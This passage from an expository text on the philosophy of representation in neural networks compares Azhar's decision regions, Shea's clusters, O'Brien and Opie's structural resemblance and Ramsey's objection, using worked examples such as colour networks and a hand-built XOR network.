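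Townsend describes Azhar's example, which has two hidden units and one output unit:

y = tanh(2h₁ + 3h₂ + 0.3)

With a threshold of 0, a positive output means class 1 and a negative one means class 2. Since tanh has the same sign as its input, the boundary is the line 2h₁ + 3h₂ + 0.3 = 0.

| Hidden state | 2h₁ + 3h₂ + 0.3 | Output | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.2) | 1.9 | 0.96 | positive |
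| (−0.9, 0.6) | 0.3 | 0.29 | positive |
| (−0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 | positive |
| (−0.2, 0) | −0.1 | −0.10 | negative |

The top two states are 1.46 apart and share a region. The bottom two are only 0.1 apart and do not.

To give a region its content, Azhar measures how strongly it goes with each class of input. For a class x and a region y, the measure is:

p(x, y) × log₂[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Here p(x, y) is the share of inputs that belong to the class and fall in the region, while p(x) and p(y) are the shares for the class and the region separately. The region means the class with the highest value. Azhar's illustration has ten inputs, one of which lands on the wrong side. If each class has five inputs and the stray one belongs to class 2, the values are:

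| Class and region | Share of inputs | Azhar's measure | Logarithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1, positive | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| Class 2, positive | 0.1 | −0.16 | −1.58 |
| Class 1, negative | 0 | 0 | minus infinity |
| Class 2, negative | 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The positive region represents class 1 and the negative region represents class 2, even though one input outside class 1 produces a hidden state in the positive region. The network misrepresents that input as class 1.

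Azhar calls his measure pointwise mutual information, but that term normally refers to the logarithm alone. His measure is each pair's contribution to the total mutual information, and the four contributions add up to 0.61 bits. The two measures can assign a region to different classes. Suppose there are 20 inputs, ten in class A, nine in B and one in C, and a region contains eight of the As and the single C. The logarithm is 0.83 for A and 1.15 for C, so the standard measure would assign the region to C. Azhar's measure is 0.33 for A and 0.06 for C, so it would assign the region to A, which is more sensible.

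This example also bears on the disjunction problem, the question of why a state that sometimes occurs with Cs means "A" and not "A or C". Azhar says that his causal-informational framework solves this problem. The measure alone cannot solve it, because "A or C" would score 0.39, more than "A" alone. "A or C" is excluded only if the analyst leaves it off the list of possible contents.

Oddly, the rule also implies that if most inputs of each class fell in the wrong region, the regions would swap meanings, and the network would count as representing most inputs correctly even though it gave the wrong output for them.

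Azhar's measure ignores distances, but information about classes can be connected to distance. According to *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025), maximising the mutual information between a layer's activity and the categories stretches the space near class boundaries and contracts it elsewhere. Harnad and colleagues found this effect when they trained networks to name lines "short" or "long". The 2025 analysis focuses on wide layers with little noise and describes the best possible layer, which training may not reach.

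### Structural resemblance

Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie treat the whole set of hidden states as a system of vehicles. Townsend explains their idea with maps. The distances between points on a road map match the distances between cities, even though the points and the cities are made of different stuff. The match can also hold between different kinds of quantity. On a weather map, for example, the spacing between lines stands for how steeply air pressure changes. O'Brien and Opie call this kind of relation second-order resemblance. In a colour network, the distances between hidden states would play the same role as the distances on the map.

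Under their formal definition, one system resembles another if at least some of its objects and relations map one-to-one onto objects and relations in the other, so that whenever a relation holds between objects in the first system, its counterpart holds between the corresponding objects in the second. They admit that this condition is weak. Almost any set of points resembles almost anything in some respect, so the theory must also specify which relations count.

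Townsend tested how well such resemblance holds in practice, using 660 networks that sorted colour samples by hue, lightness or saturation. The Munsell colour system, which organises colours by how people judge them, supplied an independent description of each task. Hues went around a circle, while lightness and saturation values went along lines. These are the average correlations between sets of distances for the 345 networks trained on the smaller collection of samples:

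| Comparison | Hue | Lightness | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states and inputs, all samples | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Hidden states and inputs, category averages | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Two networks, all samples | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Two networks, category averages | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Two networks, samples within a category | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Category averages and the Munsell system | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

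Networks trained on the same samples but different tasks correlated at only 0.07 to 0.57, so the task shaped the arrangement. Townsend concludes that structural theories explain these networks more fully than the theories of Shea and Azhar, which leave out the relations between categories.

Some of the resemblance was already in the inputs, though. The category averages of the hidden states correlate highly with both the category averages of the inputs and the Munsell system. Correlations this high imply that the input averages also correlate with the Munsell system, at roughly 0.38 or more for hue and 0.67 or more for lightness and saturation. The test for hue is also coarse, because five equally spaced points on a circle have only two different distances between them.

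The results also do not refute Shea, who accepts that the arrangement of clusters can be interesting and denies only that it determines what they represent. The agreement within categories is more of a problem for him, because it suggests that differences between states in the same cluster carry information. His thesis allows for this by adding a finer level of description wherever later processing uses those differences.

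Townsend notes that the colour networks encode relations between and within categories but do not seem to use them explicitly, and calls these relations unexploited content, a term from the philosopher Robert Cummins. But O'Brien and Opie suggest that a network's computation may depend on resemblance, and structure that the network does not use cannot play that role. Townsend's small face networks also told people apart, even though which people they treated as similar differed from network to network.

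All of these theories assume that hidden states are neatly arranged in activation space. Townsend plotted the hidden states of networks with two and three hidden units and found most of them along the edges and in the corners of the space. Prototypes were therefore often away from the middle of their regions, neighbouring clusters could merge, and the states sometimes filled only a small part of a decision region.

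### Does a network process clusters or single states?

At any moment a layer holds one hidden state, and the next layer receives that state as input, not a cluster or a region. So if content is supposed to help cause the output, clusters and regions look like the wrong vehicles. Townsend, who credits Opie with this objection, suggests in reply that every state in the region is a vehicle and that all of them have the same content. The network is sensitive to the region in the sense that every state in it leads to the same classification.

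Shea compares clusters to the digits in a computer. Voltages between 0 and 1.4 volts might all count as 0 and higher ones as 1. The exact voltage determines what happens physically, but nobody concludes from this that the digits play no role. Shea thinks the worry that clusters play no role is a general one that arises whenever a system is described at two levels.

The comparison suits decision regions better than clusters. A threshold output unit gives the same output for all states on one side of its boundary, much as a transistor does for a range of voltages. With a graded unit such as Azhar's, only the sign stays the same within a region, while the output falls from 0.96 to 0.10. Within a cluster, even the sign can differ, as in the invented layer for "give" and "gibe", where the output unit separated two states that were close together.

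Shea proposes a refinement that would fix this. The analyst measures how much a small move in each part of activation space changes the next layer's response, then redraws the clusters to follow the sharp changes. In the "give" layer, moving 0.1 along either of the first two axes changes nothing, while moving 0.1 along the third changes the output unit's net input by 1. The redrawn clusters would divide the words by vowel, just as the output unit does. Shea's clusters in this layer would then be nearly the same as Azhar's decision regions.

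### Ramsey's demand

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey argues that a state is not a representation just because it responds reliably to some condition and then causes something else. The wire between a doorbell's button and its bell does that, and we can explain the doorbell completely without saying that the wire represents a visitor. Ramsey thought many of the hidden states that researchers call representations were like the wire in this respect. He was more willing to apply the term to internal models that a system uses in place of the thing itself, as a driver uses a map.

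Shea's best reply concerns inputs that were not in the network's training data. The network's weights explain its output for each one, but not why that output is so often correct. If a new input falls in an existing cluster because it shares a relevant property with the training inputs there, that explains the success, and the explanation relies on what the cluster represents. The same approach can explain failure. In an often-told but unpublished case, a network learned to recognise photographs of camouflaged tanks and then failed on new ones. The tank photographs had all been taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, so the network had learned to tell them apart by the light.

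This reply works only where such clusters exist and explain the network's success, which Shea leaves as an empirical question. It also explains that success from outside the network, and nothing inside the network checks whether a cluster represents an input correctly.

*Meaning from matching* (Mamak and Miłkowski, 2025) sets a higher standard. In its account, a representational mechanism refers to a target, identifies some of the target's characteristics and evaluates the information it has, for example by checking whether different sources agree. Structural similarity supplies the information. The paper uses a formal mapping between two ways of classifying things, such as typed marks on a page and digital letters, where a mark belongs to a type exactly when its counterpart belongs to the matching type. Partial matches are also allowed. A text-recognition program relies on such a correspondence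 when it uses the rest of a word to guess a smudged letter.

They present this as an answer to recent critics of representation, including Facchin and Kohár, and argue that content has effects through networks of such correspondences, where one correspondence can reveal an error in another. They think representational similarity analysis can detect these networks, but accept that it cannot show by itself that a representational mechanism is at work. A simple classifier does not obviously meet their standard, because the comparison between its output and the target is part of the training procedure and stops when training ends.

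Another challenge is how to choose which content a response represents. Frances Egan argues that a neuroscientist who finds a response to faces could equally well describe it as a response to face-like shapes or to two dots above a curved line, since all three correlate with the response. She considers "face" merely the most intuitive label. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* defends the explanatory role of content against this argument.

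### Does the XOR unit represent "both inputs on"?

The hand-built XOR network has a single hidden unit, which turns on only for 11 and cancels the two direct connections to the output. It is tempting to say that the unit represents "both inputs on". The theories do not all agree:

| Theory | Vehicle | Result for the XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| Microfeatures | single unit | the unit means "both inputs on" |
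| Churchland | point among other points | the unit means nothing alone; the state for 11 lies farthest from the rest |
| Shea | cluster | the rule gives "both inputs on", but there are no new inputs to explain |
| Azhar | decision region | the regions mean "XOR is 1" and "XOR is 0" |
| O'Brien and Opie | whole set of states | depends on which relation in the task has to match |

For Azhar's theory, we have to include the direct connections, because the hidden activation alone doesn't determine the output. If we apply his measure to the unit's two states anyway, the result depends on which classes we use: "on" means "the answer is 0" if we use the two XOR classes, but 11 if we treat each of the four inputs as a separate class.

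Structural resemblance is clearest in the network with an OR unit and an AND unit, where two hidden states lie farther apart the more their inputs differ in the number of active inputs. The distances match these counts but not the XOR answers, because 00 and 11 have the same answer and their states are the farthest apart. Whether the states qualify as a representation may therefore depend on whether the task is defined as counting or as XOR.

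Neuroscientists have a more practical test. *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) lists four things they try to establish before saying that a neural response represents a feature: the response is sensitive to the feature, specific to it, invariant to other features, and functional downstream. The XOR unit passes for "both inputs on". It changes whenever that feature changes, no other difference between the four inputs affects it, and without it the network would output 1 for 11. But it also passes for "the inputs add up to more than 1.5" and for "OR gives the wrong answer here", because all three descriptions are true of only one of the four inputs, 11.

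For the four inputs, we need only say that the unit helps to compute the output. A table with four rows lists everything the network does, and we can predict nothing further by calling the unit a representation, which is Ramsey's objection in its simplest form.

The case that the hidden unit represents something is stronger if the inputs can vary. Suppose the network receives 0.9 and 0.8, a noisy version of 11. The hidden unit turns on, the output unit gets 1.7 − 2 = −0.3, and the network gives the correct answer, 0. The unit has grouped a new input with 11, and "both inputs on" explains why that grouping was right. But suppose the inputs are 1.6 and 0. The unit turns on again and the network answers 0, although only one input is active. If the unit represents "both inputs on", it has misrepresented the input, which explains the wrong answer. If it represents "the sum is above 1.5" instead,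 it was correct, and the mistake lies in using the sum to decide.

Both accounts fit the weights equally well. "Both inputs on" has the advantage of connecting the unit to the task, as Shea's rule requires. It is a reasonable content for the unit if the network has to deal with noise, but it comes partly from our decision about what the network is for.

The network trained in 1986 solves XOR without detecting the input 11, so the task does not require a unit that represents "both inputs on". The unit in the hand-built network can still represent this. Two people can do the same sum through different intermediate results, and each result still represents something.

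Shea holds that a network's development partly determines what its states mean, but Rumelhart and colleagues chose the first network's weights by hand. A network that reached exactly the same weights through training would behave identically on every input, but only the trained network would have the history on which Shea's theory relies. Shea says the theory could drop the requirement for such a history, but that doing so would weaken the reason for giving the states content at all.
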